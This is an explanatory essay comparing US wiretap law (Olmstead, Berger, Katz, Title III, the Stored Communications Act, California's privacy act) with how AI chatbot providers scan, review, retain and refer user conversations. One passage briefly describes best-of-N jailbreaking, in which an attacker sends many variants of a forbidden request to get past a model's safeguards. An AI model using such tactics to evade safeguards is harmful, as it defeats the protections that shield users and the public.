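# Limits on AI companies' monitoring of user conversations: what wiretap law offers

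## What is being monitored, and what did wiretap law set out to limit?

Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, monitor users' conversations. Software checks users' messages and the chatbot's replies for signs of misuse, employees read some of the conversations it flags, and the companies occasionally pass one to the police. Since 1968, American police who want to listen to private conversations have had to follow a federal statute known as Title III, or the Wiretap Act. It requires them to show that they need to listen, avoid capturing innocent talk, and report yearly statistics on their wiretaps. Whether the same duties could limit the companies' monitoring depends in large part on how similar the two kinds of monitoring are.

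### One message and its readers

A message to a chatbot goes to the provider, the company that runs the service. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the case of a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who allegedly told Claude of a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged her chat logs for closer examination. An employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She now faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida. The sheriff told reporters that she had admitted to using Claude like a "diary". According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), the story rests on the arrest report, and Anthropic has not confirmed the case.

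People may also read chats for reasons unrelated to crime. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI pays these contractors to rate the chatbot's replies. They do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes reveals roughly where the person lives. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for users who have switched a setting on, and Google warns Gemini users that people review some saved chats. This kind of reading is separate from scanning, the automated search for misuse, and from the human review that follows a flag.

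AI providers scan conversations because a model that answers almost any question can also help someone who means harm. OpenAI's usage policies cover threats, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity and the destruction of property or systems, which includes much cybercrime. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company looks for breaches using classifiers (models that score how likely text is to belong to a category such as weapons planning) and other automated tools, and trained staff assess what these flag. Some users also try to make the models generate sexual material involving children, and OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes monitoring to catch them. Planned violence became a pressing concern in 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI staff had known for months about the ChatGPT logs of the person who carried out a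 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

When a provider finds that a user has broken its rules, it can impose the penalties available to a business. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, restrictions and loss of the account, which users can appeal to OpenAI. Most cases go no further than the company and the user. The state, by contrast, searches for evidence that will stand up in court and can use it to put people in prison. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution therefore forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonably cautious person to believe that a crime has taken place or is under way.

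That Amendment restrains the government. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court left a person's right "to be let alone by other people" largely to state law. So a provider that reads messages on its own initiative, to enforce its own terms, does not need a warrant. The separation between company and government weakens when the provider makes a referral, meaning it gives the police information about a user without an order to do so. In the Florida case, a check against a company's rules led to a felony charge, and on the reported facts no judge decided beforehand whether anyone should read what the woman had written.

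### Wiretapping before 1968

The federal wiretap rules that now bind the police took forty years to develop, starting with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Olmstead v. United States* (1928). Federal agents listened to the telephones of a Seattle bootlegging business that Olmstead managed for nearly five months and filled 775 typewritten pages with notes. They attached their wires in the basement of an office building and in the streets near the suspects' houses, so they never trespassed on the suspects' property. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the Fourth Amendment protected material things, and that officers who only listened had neither searched nor seized anything. He added that Congress could pass a law keeping intercepted calls out of federal trials.

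The vote was five to four, according to the National Constitution Center's *Olmstead case was a watershed for Supreme Court*, and the dissents have had more lasting influence than the ruling. Justice Brandeis pointed out that tapping one man's line also taps everyone he calls and everyone who calls him. He called general warrants, the open-ended search powers that British customs officers had used in the American colonies, "puny instruments" compared with wiretapping. Justice Holmes stressed that wiretapping was a crime in the state of Washington, and said he would rather let some criminals escape than have the government "play an ignoble part".

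In 1934 Congress passed the Communications Act, which prohibited intercepting and divulging messages. The Supreme Court applied it to federal agents in 1937 and two years later barred evidence that they had derived from tapped calls. *Mission Creep and Wiretap Act 'Super Warrants'* (Granick, Toomey and colleagues, 2019) traces how the tapping continued anyway. Attorney General Robert Jackson banned federal wiretaps in 1940, but the ban lasted only about two months, until President Roosevelt told him in a confidential memo that the Court's rulings did not reach national security cases. The Justice Department then took the position that the Act barred agents from divulging what they heard but not from collecting it. It conducted six wiretaps in 1940 and 517 in 1944. Telephone companies in Boston, Chicago and New Orleans supplied secret taps to the police, who agreed to keep quiet about the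 help. Herman Schwartz notes in an encyclopedia entry on the subject that private parties also tapped extensively and that prosecutions were few.

The limits that existed in these years came mostly from the Justice Department's own policy, which the department could change. In 1931 it allowed taps in cases against bootlegging syndicates, with a senior official's approval. By December it had extended this to any "exceptional" case of serious crime.

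### What *Berger* and *Katz* changed

In June 1967, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York statute that let judges approve eavesdropping, in *Berger v. New York*. The case began when a bar owner complained that the State Liquor Authority had raided him because he would not pay a bribe for his licence. Investigators gave him a recorder, and an Authority employee quoted him a price of $10,000 and sent him to a lawyer. A judge let the investigators bug the lawyer's office for 60 days, and what they heard led them to bug a second office. After about two weeks they had uncovered a conspiracy to bribe the Authority's chairman, and a trial court convicted Berger as the go-between.

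A judge had signed the orders, so New York had met one requirement of the Fourth Amendment. The justices objected to how little the statute required the police to tell that judge. An officer had to swear only that there was reasonable ground to believe he would find evidence of crime, without saying which crime. He had to name the people he wanted to overhear but not describe the conversations he was after, which Justice Clark said gave him a "roving commission" to seize them all. One showing of cause allowed the police to listen to everyone who came into the room, 24 hours a day, for two months. The order could then be renewed merely on a finding that renewal was in the public interest.

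The officer could also keep listening after he had what he was looking for. Nobody had to notify the people he overheard, and the state did not have to offer any special facts to justify the secrecy. He did not have to report to the judge on what he had seized, which left him to decide how to use the words of innocent and guilty people alike. Clark compared this to colonial general warrants. He also reported that the Court had found "no empirical statistics" on the claim that police could not fight organized crime without bugs.

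Justice Douglas, who agreed with the result, called the ordinary wiretap a "dragnet". He cited the espionage case against Judith Coplon, in which wiretaps recorded her talking to her mother and planning her defence with her lawyer.

Six months later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Katz*. FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a public telephone booth in Los Angeles, from which Katz passed gambling information to Miami and Boston. The government relied on *Olmstead* because its agents had never entered the booth. The Court dropped the trespass rule and held that the Fourth Amendment protects people wherever they are. Someone who shuts the door of a booth and pays for a call may therefore assume that nobody is broadcasting it to the world.

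The agents in *Katz* waited until they had strong grounds to suspect the defendant, recorded only during the short periods when he used the booth, and tried to overhear nobody else. The Court accepted that a judge could have authorized exactly this surveillance, but it reversed the conviction because the agents had set those limits themselves. No magistrate had weighed their reasons or set the limits in advance, and none received an account afterwards of what they had seized.

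### The compromise of 1968

The two rulings gave Congress what Granick and colleagues call a blueprint for a lawful wiretap statute, but did not settle whether there should be one. President Johnson had asked Congress in January 1967 to outlaw all wiretapping except where national security was at stake, and his administration proposed a bill to do it. Prosecutors favored wiretapping. Manhattan's district attorney had testified in 1962 that without wiretaps his office could not have convicted leading figures of the underworld. Congress chose to allow wiretapping under court supervision and set the rules in Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. Johnson signed the Act reluctantly and found its wiretap provisions especially distasteful, according to Murphy's *Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act 92 Stat. 3795 (1968)*.

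Congress explained why it both allowed and limited wiretapping in the findings it attached to the law, which accompany the text in the U.S. Code's *Wire and Electronic Communications Interception and Interception of Oral Communications* (2024). It called interception "an indispensable aid to law enforcement", but it also sought to protect the privacy of innocent persons by keeping every wiretap under a court's control and limiting wiretaps to major types of crime.

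Opinions differ on how well Title III protects privacy. A national commission reviewed the statute in 1976, and its majority thought that the procedures had effectively minimized the invasion of privacy, while a sizable minority still saw substantial invasions. Granick and colleagues, three of whom worked for civil liberties organizations, argue that Title III gave respectability to a practice that many lawmakers had wanted to ban. Their argument matters here because privacy advocates often cite the statute as the gold standard for regulating other kinds of surveillance.

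### What a Title III order requires

Title III begins with a ban that applies to everyone, corporations included. It is an offence to intercept a wire, oral or electronic communication intentionally unless the statute provides an exception. To intercept means to acquire the contents of a communication with a device, and most courts add that this must happen while the message is in transmission. Congress brought in electronic communications in 1986, which is how a law about telephone taps came to cover email and other text. The police get their exception by way of a court order. Seven requirements surround it, most of them in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*:

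- Probable cause: the judge must find grounds to believe that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a particular offence, and that the tap will capture communications about it.
- Listed offences: the crime must be one of those that Congress named in the statute.
- Necessity: investigators must explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous.
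- Minimization: they must run the tap so as to capture as little irrelevant conversation as possible.
- Thirty-day limit: they must stop once they have what they sought, and after 30 days at the latest unless a judge repeats the findings and grants an extension.
- Notice: within 90 days of the end of the tap the judge must have the people named in the order told about it, though a judge may postpone this for good cause.
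- Reporting: the courts' Administrative Office sends Congress yearly statistics on the orders, the Wiretap Report.

Several of these limits respond directly to defects the justices listed in *Berger*. An order can last thirty days, where New York had allowed two months, and a renewal requires fresh findings, where a reference to the public interest had been enough. The necessity requirement has no exact counterpart among those defects. With it, Congress addressed whether the police needed to listen at all.

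The limits are looser for text and in emergencies. Investigators may intercept speech only for the listed offences, but they may intercept email and other text for any federal felony, as the Justice Department's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Applications* explains. If someone faces immediate danger of death or serious injury, specially designated officers may start listening before they apply to a judge, but they must apply within 48 hours.

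### Suspecting someone and scanning everyone

Wiretap law requires suspicion before anyone listens. Officers must connect a particular crime to a telephone line or an account, and usually to a person, and persuade a judge that the connection is real. An AI provider's software instead scans the conversations of users in general, and any suspicion comes from the scan. Nothing in the reports of the Florida case suggests that anyone suspected the woman before Anthropic's software flagged her.

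A police programme built like that would fail the *Berger* test on nearly every count, because it would name no person or particular crime and have no end date. The comparison is only partly fair to the companies, though. Software does most of the monitoring, and reviewers see no part of most conversations. The user is also writing to the provider itself, whereas a wiretapper intercepts a conversation between other people.

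Still, users confide in chatbots, and the companies themselves set most of the limits on who reads what they say. OpenAI says its reviewers have restricted access, use secure systems and are bound by confidentiality. These limits may work well, but they are self-imposed, and the justices in *Katz* would not accept self-imposed restraint from the FBI.

Applying Title III's duties to AI companies would not be simple. A detective can tell a judge which other methods he has tried on a suspect, but a company that scans millions of people has no suspect to try them on. It is just as hard to say which conversations are irrelevant when there is no investigation. Yearly statistics look easier, since a company can count flags and referrals without suspecting anyone beforehand. It remains unclear whether rules written for police who already suspect someone can restrain companies that check everyone,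 and how much of those rules could be kept after adapting them.

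## How do AI companies scan conversations for misuse?

Software first checks a message while the user waits for a reply, and it can block the exchange. Later checks look for patterns across the user's chats, and human review comes last. OpenAI described this sequence for ChatGPT in April 2026, and Anthropic and Microsoft also combine automated checks with human review. The companies differ more in how long they keep what they find and which customers they exempt.

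### From a message to a ban

According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), the company uses classifiers to assess text, images and audio in real time and block harmful material. OpenAI sets the score at which its system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more people who mean harm, but it also catches more harmless users, such as novelists and chemistry students. OpenAI's public accounts of its monitoring do not include its thresholds.

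In April OpenAI listed several other tools alongside classifiers. Hash matching reduces a file to a short code and compares that code with those of files known to be illegal, so it can recognize copies of known child abuse images but not new ones. Blocklists hold forbidden items such as search terms or web addresses, and some of OpenAI's come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images online. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, can consider more context than hash matching or blocklists. OpenAI has not explained which tool handles which cases.

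OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse some requests, but it can also ban users based on their chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had asked it to edit status reports on such operations, and OpenAI's investigators inferred from these reports that the campaign had probably gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI banned the account.

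Some misuse can't be detected from a single message. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also consist of many small tasks that look ordinary one by one. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI looks mainly at patterns of behavior when it searches for organized abuse. Software can compare messages from different days only if the company has stored them, which is the companies' main argument for keeping conversations.

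An automated flag or a report from another user can prompt a human review. The reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time, because automated systems can detect a sign of danger without identifying what the user intends. People ask ChatGPT about violence because they are writing fiction, studying history or frightened by the news. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer examination. In the few cases that suggest serious real-world harm, staff assess the risk against structured criteria and refer some cases to the police.

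OpenAI's penalties depend on how severe the breach is and whether the user has broken the rules before, among other things. After a ban, it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI says it "may" notify users when it acts against them. Neither of its two descriptions of enforcement mentions telling users that a reviewer read their chats and found no violation. By contrast, Title III requires notice to the people named in a wiretap order even if the police heard nothing useful. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) recommends that providers tell users when a conversation goes to human review, where feasible, or give them a log of the kinds of access.

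OpenAI's February 2026 report on malicious use also shows how much its investigators can learn. One group of accounts, very probably in Cambodia, ran a fake dating agency that defrauded Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT for nearly everything, so the investigators could read their messages to victims, their financial accounts, a tax question from someone who gave his occupation as "scammer", and daily reports that identified each victim and estimated how much more money the group could extract from him. OpenAI blacked out details in the excerpts it published.

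Few people would object to anyone reading a fraudster's files, but these logs also contained the identities and losses of victims who had never sent OpenAI anything. Justice Brandeis raised the same problem in his *Olmstead* dissent, where he objected that a wiretap invades the privacy of the people at both ends of the line. Ordinary users also discuss other people in their chats, such as a sick parent or a difficult colleague.

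### How long the record lasts

Anthropic is the most specific about consumer chats. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, as of July 2026, a chat that the user deletes disappears from the history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the messages and replies for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. According to Anthropic, its terms for organizations had the same two limits in November 2025. The company also reserves a general right to keep chats for as long as it needs them to combat violations, so deleting a flagged chat may not remove it from the company's storage.

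For up to five years after the text of a chat is gone, Anthropic may keep a score showing that its software found the chat dangerous. These scores have legitimate uses, since they help the company spot repeat offenders and test its classifiers. But without the text, no one can check whether the software was right, and a user who wanted to contest an old score would have little to work with.

Businesses connect their own software to OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI, whose API terms date from November 2026, says it keeps abuse monitoring logs for the API for up to 30 days by default. The logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps flagged ChatGPT conversations in either of its accounts of enforcement.

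OpenAI deletes each message after 30 days but keeps collecting new ones, so it always holds the latest month of messages. Title III's thirty-day limit, by contrast, ends the listening itself.

### Which customers are exempt

Some business customers can avoid having their conversations stored. OpenAI offers approved API customers a choice between zero data retention and modified abuse monitoring. Both keep the customer's prompts and the model's replies out of the monitoring logs, and zero data retention also prevents some of the storage used by certain features. In return, customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

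According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's safety systems evaluate each interaction as it happens, even for customers whose data is exempt from storage. OpenAI also scans these customers' uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags so that a person can check them, because US law requires it to report such material. After written notice, it can withdraw a particular customer's exemption for certain models if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then store whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it.

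Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, similarly stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, but stores none for customers approved for modified monitoring, according to a reply on its support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025). Microsoft warned these customers in its documentation that detection may be less accurate when nobody reviews the flags. This suggests that human reviewers correct a meaningful number of the software's mistakes, though Microsoft gave no error rates.

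In June 2026, Anthropic instead began keeping all prompts sent to some Claude models, and the replies, for at least 30 days, even for organizations that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, whose abilities in areas such as cybersecurity could make misuse more dangerous. The list began with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and by November it included Fable 5.2, which is on general sale. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying on other Claude models.

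For the organizations affected, no Anthropic staff can read the stored conversations by default. If the automated systems flag something, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do. This log would help an outside inspector check whether reviewers had followed the rules. Anthropic currently holds it, although eligible organizations can have their own access logs.

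Many customers in regulated industries could not accept the new rule. On 19 August OpenAI said it was testing a way to serve its most advanced models to businesses without keeping their data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Weeks later Anthropic announced a scheme that lets customers hold the stored data themselves, and it let eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention until the scheme was ready. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic.

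Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company had wanted to store data. Misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and some of it comes from criminals who have stolen a customer's login. Even a trustworthy bank may have an account that someone else is abusing, which is a good reason not to exempt customers on reputation alone. Still, Anthropic was willing to go without the stored data for a while where customers had strong reasons to object, so it evidently judged the risk tolerable for some of them.

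Zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's plans for ordinary users (Free, Go, Plus and Pro), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Several chatbots offer "temporary" or "incognito" modes, but these give less protection. According to Christakis, they generally keep a chat out of the user's history and out of training, but still allow the provider some short-term storage and access to prevent abuse.

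The table compares the main services, with the date of the terms or source in brackets. Google's entry comes from Christakis, who collected the companies' terms in February 2026.

| Service | What the company scans | Who may read it | How long it keeps the material | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (April to August 2026) | Text, images, audio and account behavior | Trained reviewers; authorized staff and contractors | Enforcement pages give no period for flagged chats | Nobody on the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans |
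| OpenAI, API (November 2026) | Prompts, replies and uploaded files | Reviewers, for flagged content | Up to 30 days, including classifier results; longer to prevent harm or if the law requires it | Approved customers, except for suspected child abuse images |
| Anthropic, consumer Claude (July 2026) | Chats and coding sessions | Employees, after a flag | Flagged chats up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | No consumer plan |
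| Anthropic, Covered Models for businesses (November 2026) | All traffic in real time, and stored data over at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers, with logged access | At least 30 days; longer for flagged material | Eligible customers, for a limited time and from storage only |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI (2025) | Prompts and generated content | Human reviewers | Up to 30 days | Customers approved for modified abuse monitoring |
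| Google, consumer Gemini (Christakis, February 2026) | Consumer chats | Human reviewers | Reviewed chats up to 3 years, even if the user deletes them | Temporary chats shorten storage only |

The evidence on Meta and xAI comes from outside studies and mostly concerns people reading chats and companies training models on them, not scanning. Christakis found that the companies behind all five chatbots he examined, including xAI's Grok, reserve the right to have people read conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six American developers, including Meta, as of May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The policies often lacked essential information, and a ChatGPT user would have had to consult at least six documents to learn how OpenAI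 handled chats.

### Reading chats to improve the models

In August 2026, OpenAI listed on a help page four reasons why authorized staff and outside contractors may access chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user who has contacted support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Users can opt out only of model improvement. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms that ChatGPT trains on people's conversations unless they opt out.

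In September, 404 Media revealed Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for contractors' work rating ChatGPT's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts, and reported that what the contractors read could include whole conversations. The documents showed contractors teaching the model to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human.

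OpenAI told 404 Media that it tries to remove personal information before the prompts reach the contractors, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. The leaked material showed that reviewers did receive some. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter to remove the information. Constantin points out that OpenAI acknowledges on the model's page that the filter makes mistakes, can miss uncommon identifiers and may remove too little when it has limited context.

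No filter of this kind can fully solve the problem, because people can be identified without their names. If a woman mentions her rare illness, her small town and her job as its only vet, a neighbor would recognize her. The memory summaries that the contractors see also restore some of the context that the filter was meant to remove.

Users probably did not know about any of this. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer at first, but pointed to a help page after publication. Its August help page disclosed the practice, but few people read help pages before they start typing. Someone who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. When Christakis compared the five chatbots in February, only Gemini's interface warned users not to enter anything they would not want a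 reviewer to see.

Catching misuse and improving products also overlap. The tracking site ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy, as of May 2026, that lets the company use flagged conversations to improve its models even if the user has opted out. The clause covers improving its detection of harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing safety research. Those purposes are reasonable, and better classifiers might flag fewer innocent people. But an automated flag then overrides the user's choice to opt out, and the user may never learn of it.

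### What the companies leave out

No company says what share of conversations its software flags or what share people read. OpenAI says in-depth investigations cover a "limited subset" of cases but gives no number. Its accounts of enforcement also omit how many reviewers it employs and how often they dismiss a flag as a false alarm. The companies mostly publish counts of banned accounts and reports to authorities, which cover the cases where the software was right or staff believed it was.

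The missing share matters because ChatGPT has so many users, more than 900 million according to Cox. If each of them had one conversation a week and the software flagged one conversation in a million, reviewers would have 900 a week to read, which a small team could manage. If it flagged one in ten thousand, they would have 90,000, and at ten minutes each the work would take about 375 people full time. OpenAI's description of its process would fit either rate.

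## Does United States law already limit this scanning?

Title III's ban on interception applies to companies as well as the police, so a user could in principle sue an AI provider for scanning her messages. She would have to show that the scan was an interception and that none of the statute's exceptions covered it. Three of those exceptions might well apply.

### Whether a chat is a communication

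The Wiretap Act's definition of an electronic communication covers almost any transfer of writing, images, sounds or data over a network. Chatbot conversations may not seem to fit, because a communication usually has a person at each end. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that website visitors also exchange messages with a computer, and that courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. Search queries have counted as "contents", so prompts should too, and she thinks the model's replies are just as easy to classify. She quotes Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, specialists in digital surveillance, who argue from the legislative history that a prompt qualifies even if no second person receives it.

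All three were writing about the Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 statute on access to and disclosure of messages that a provider holds. The SCA borrows its definitions from the Wiretap Act, so the argument also applies to the Wiretap Act. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel broadly agreed, but conceded that the SCA's outdated definitions could persuade a court otherwise.

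Timing is a bigger obstacle for the user, because most courts hold that only messages in transmission can be intercepted. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled this way in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), after an airline executive accessed a pilot's private website. A provider's pattern searches of past chats and its human reviews both use stored copies, so only the real-time check could be an interception, and the provider can argue that a message is no longer in transit once it reaches its addressee.

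### The provider's own consent

Federal law allows a party to a conversation to record it, or let someone else listen, without telling the other side. A person who types into ChatGPT is writing to OpenAI's system, which writes back. On the most natural reading, OpenAI is therefore a party, as a bank is when a customer phones its automated line, and does not need the user's consent.

The law is less clear when a shop or clinic builds its own chatbot on an AI company's model, because customers think they are talking to the shop or clinic. The closest recent case, *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, concerns a patient's phone calls to a dental clinic. The clinic had outsourced administrative work to Heartland, which had hired RingCentral, whose AI software transcribes and analyzes calls as they happen. When the patient sued,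 RingCentral argued that it was also a party to the calls. Judge Lindsay Jenkins noted that courts disagree about technology suppliers and left the question open. One court had compared TikTok, whose app contains a browser for visiting other companies' websites, to the phone company, while another had held that a supplier of chat software was not an eavesdropper.

Even if the AI company is an outsider, the shop is a party to the conversation, and federal law requires only one party's consent. Jenkins saw a difficulty here too. If the clinic's own staff had answered the calls, the clinic would have had to consent, and nobody claimed that it had expressly agreed to RingCentral's access. The clinic had a contract with Heartland, which had one with RingCentral. Neither side had briefed the court on whether consent passes down such a chain of contracts, so she did not decide the question. Companies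 that resell AI models inside their own software create similar chains.

One-party consent does not protect someone who intercepts a message to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong). Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Courts Allow Adtech And Edtech ECPA Claims To Proceed* describes a split among courts over how far this limit goes. One judge indicated that disclosing identifiable health information, which can be a crime under the federal health privacy law HIPAA, might be enough to remove the protection. A hospital whose chatbot passed patients' messages to advertisers could therefore lose it. Searching messages for threats or weapons planning seems unlikely to trigger the limit.

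### What users agree to

A provider that failed to qualify as a party would cite its terms of service. OpenAI already uses this defense in a suit by a ChatGPT user who alleges that it disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. It argues that she accepted terms and a privacy policy that let it disclose prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

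The date of a company's terms can matter. PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* covers a complaint filed in May 2026 over tracking code on ChatGPT's website. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had updated its US privacy policy to disclose for the first time that it shares user information with marketing partners for targeting. Most of the alleged conduct happened before that update, so the new wording may not help OpenAI much.

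The purpose of the scanning matters too. Google's software scanned Gmail messages to target advertisements and build profiles of users. When it was sued, Google argued that users had agreed to this because its terms reserved a right to screen and filter content. In September 2013, Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court for Northern California rejected that defense at the pleading stage, where a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true. She reasoned that by warning users about filtering out objectionable material, Google had not told them that it would read their mail for advertising.

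Koh's reasoning helps AI companies when they scan conversations for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose this scanning, so users who accept their terms have probably consented to it, even if few read them. The reasoning helps OpenAI less with Project Lily, which is not a search for misuse and which the company disclosed on a help page.

### The ordinary course of business

Under the third exception, monitoring is not interception if a provider of an electronic communication service does it with equipment used in the ordinary course of its business. In the Gmail case, Koh read the exception narrowly, as protecting only scanning that helped to deliver email or was incidental to delivering it, and in her view Google's alleged use of the contents in unrelated services was neither. About ten weeks later, another judge in the same district extended the exception to anything that serves a provider's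 legitimate business purposes. The Gmail case never reached trial. Koh refused in 2014 to let the users sue as a class, because some might have consented and others not.

Jenkins applied the exception in the Heartland case without choosing between the two readings, because she thought RingCentral met even the narrow one. RingCentral advertises an "AI-powered business communications platform" that provides live transcripts, summaries and an analysis of the caller's tone. It could not sell these features without listening to calls. The patient, Megan Lisota, objected that RingCentral also used the calls to refine its AI for other customers. Jenkins considered this use at least incidental to the service. She found the advertising cases different because Google's advertisements only paid for Gmail, whereas training on calls directly improved RingCentral's product.

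Jenkins dismissed the claim in January 2026 but allowed Lisota to try again. She dismissed it for good in July, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. Lisota had argued that the companies' reading left the exception without a limiting principle. Jenkins replied that the facts fell "well within the one that plainly exists", Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

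Lisota's objection still has some force. If a provider's advertising determines what its service is, the provider can widen the exception by advertising more features. RingCentral's customers chose those features, but the patients on the other end of the line did not. The decision also came from a trial judge in Illinois, so other courts are free to disagree.

An AI company's checks for misuse look easier to defend than Google's advertising. They resemble a spam filter, which isn't needed to send an email but which most people would consider part of running an email service. Under Jenkins's reasoning, training models on chats would probably qualify as well. The exception covers only providers of an electronic communication service, so Pfefferkorn's argument that AI companies are such providers would help them here. A separate clause also lets these providers monitor to protect their own service,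 a power that telephone companies have also used.

### Why California is different

California's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 requires the consent of everyone in a conversation, so a shop's consent alone does not cover the company that supplies its chatbot. Plaintiffs can claim $5,000 per violation without proving harm, so a class action over a busy website can involve very large sums. Loring, Ramsden and Lee (2026) found in *The Chatbot on the Witness Stand* that plaintiffs filed more chatbot wiretap cases in 2025 than in the previous several years combined.

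Under the section that most of these plaintiffs use, a party to a conversation still cannot be liable for eavesdropping on it. The cases therefore depend on whether the supplier is a separate listener. Some judges treat the supplier as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Others ask only whether it could use them that way.

Plaintiffs won an important ruling in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned Google's AI software for customer-service calls. Google said that its contracts barred it from using the calls to improve its models without the customer's permission, and that it had not done so. The judge let the case go ahead because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Google was able to use the calls this way.

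In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the shoe company in a suit over its website's chat feature. The case had passed the pleading stage, so the plaintiff had to produce evidence, and the court held that the technical capability to intercept was not enough without proof of an actual interception. Suits may therefore survive long enough to force a settlement even when the plaintiffs would lose later. Holland & Knight (2026) found that many, but not all, rulings on motions to dismiss in the six months to May 2026 favored plaintiffs.

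A plaintiff might have less trouble finding evidence against an AI company, because OpenAI openly checks and logs API traffic to enforce its own policies. She would not have to guess what it could do with her messages, but she would still have to show that it read them in transit and that enforcing its own policies counts as an independent use. A banner saying that the shop may record the chat might not protect the companies, because, according to Loring and colleagues, it may fail to tell users about the supplier and what it does with their messages.

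California law gives much less protection to someone who uses ChatGPT directly, because OpenAI is the other party to the conversation. Another section of the Act prohibits even participants from recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. But people who type to a chatbot know that it receives their words in writing, and their chat history shows that it keeps them.

Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Their claim that OpenAI misled them may be more useful than a wiretap claim, because the contractors rate chats after they take place and OpenAI can say that the contractors work on its behalf. If the users win on that claim,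 OpenAI could probably continue the reviews after describing them more clearly. The suit challenges reviews for product improvement, so it may do little to limit scanning for misuse.

### Access to stored chats

Most monitoring uses stored copies, but the Stored Communications Act (SCA) may not limit it. Section 2701 makes it an offence to access a communication service's systems without authorization and obtain stored messages, but subsection (c) exempts conduct that the service's provider authorizes. In *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an agent's email on its own server. An AI company that lets its employees open flagged chats can make the same argument, and the exemption does not require the company to have a good reason.

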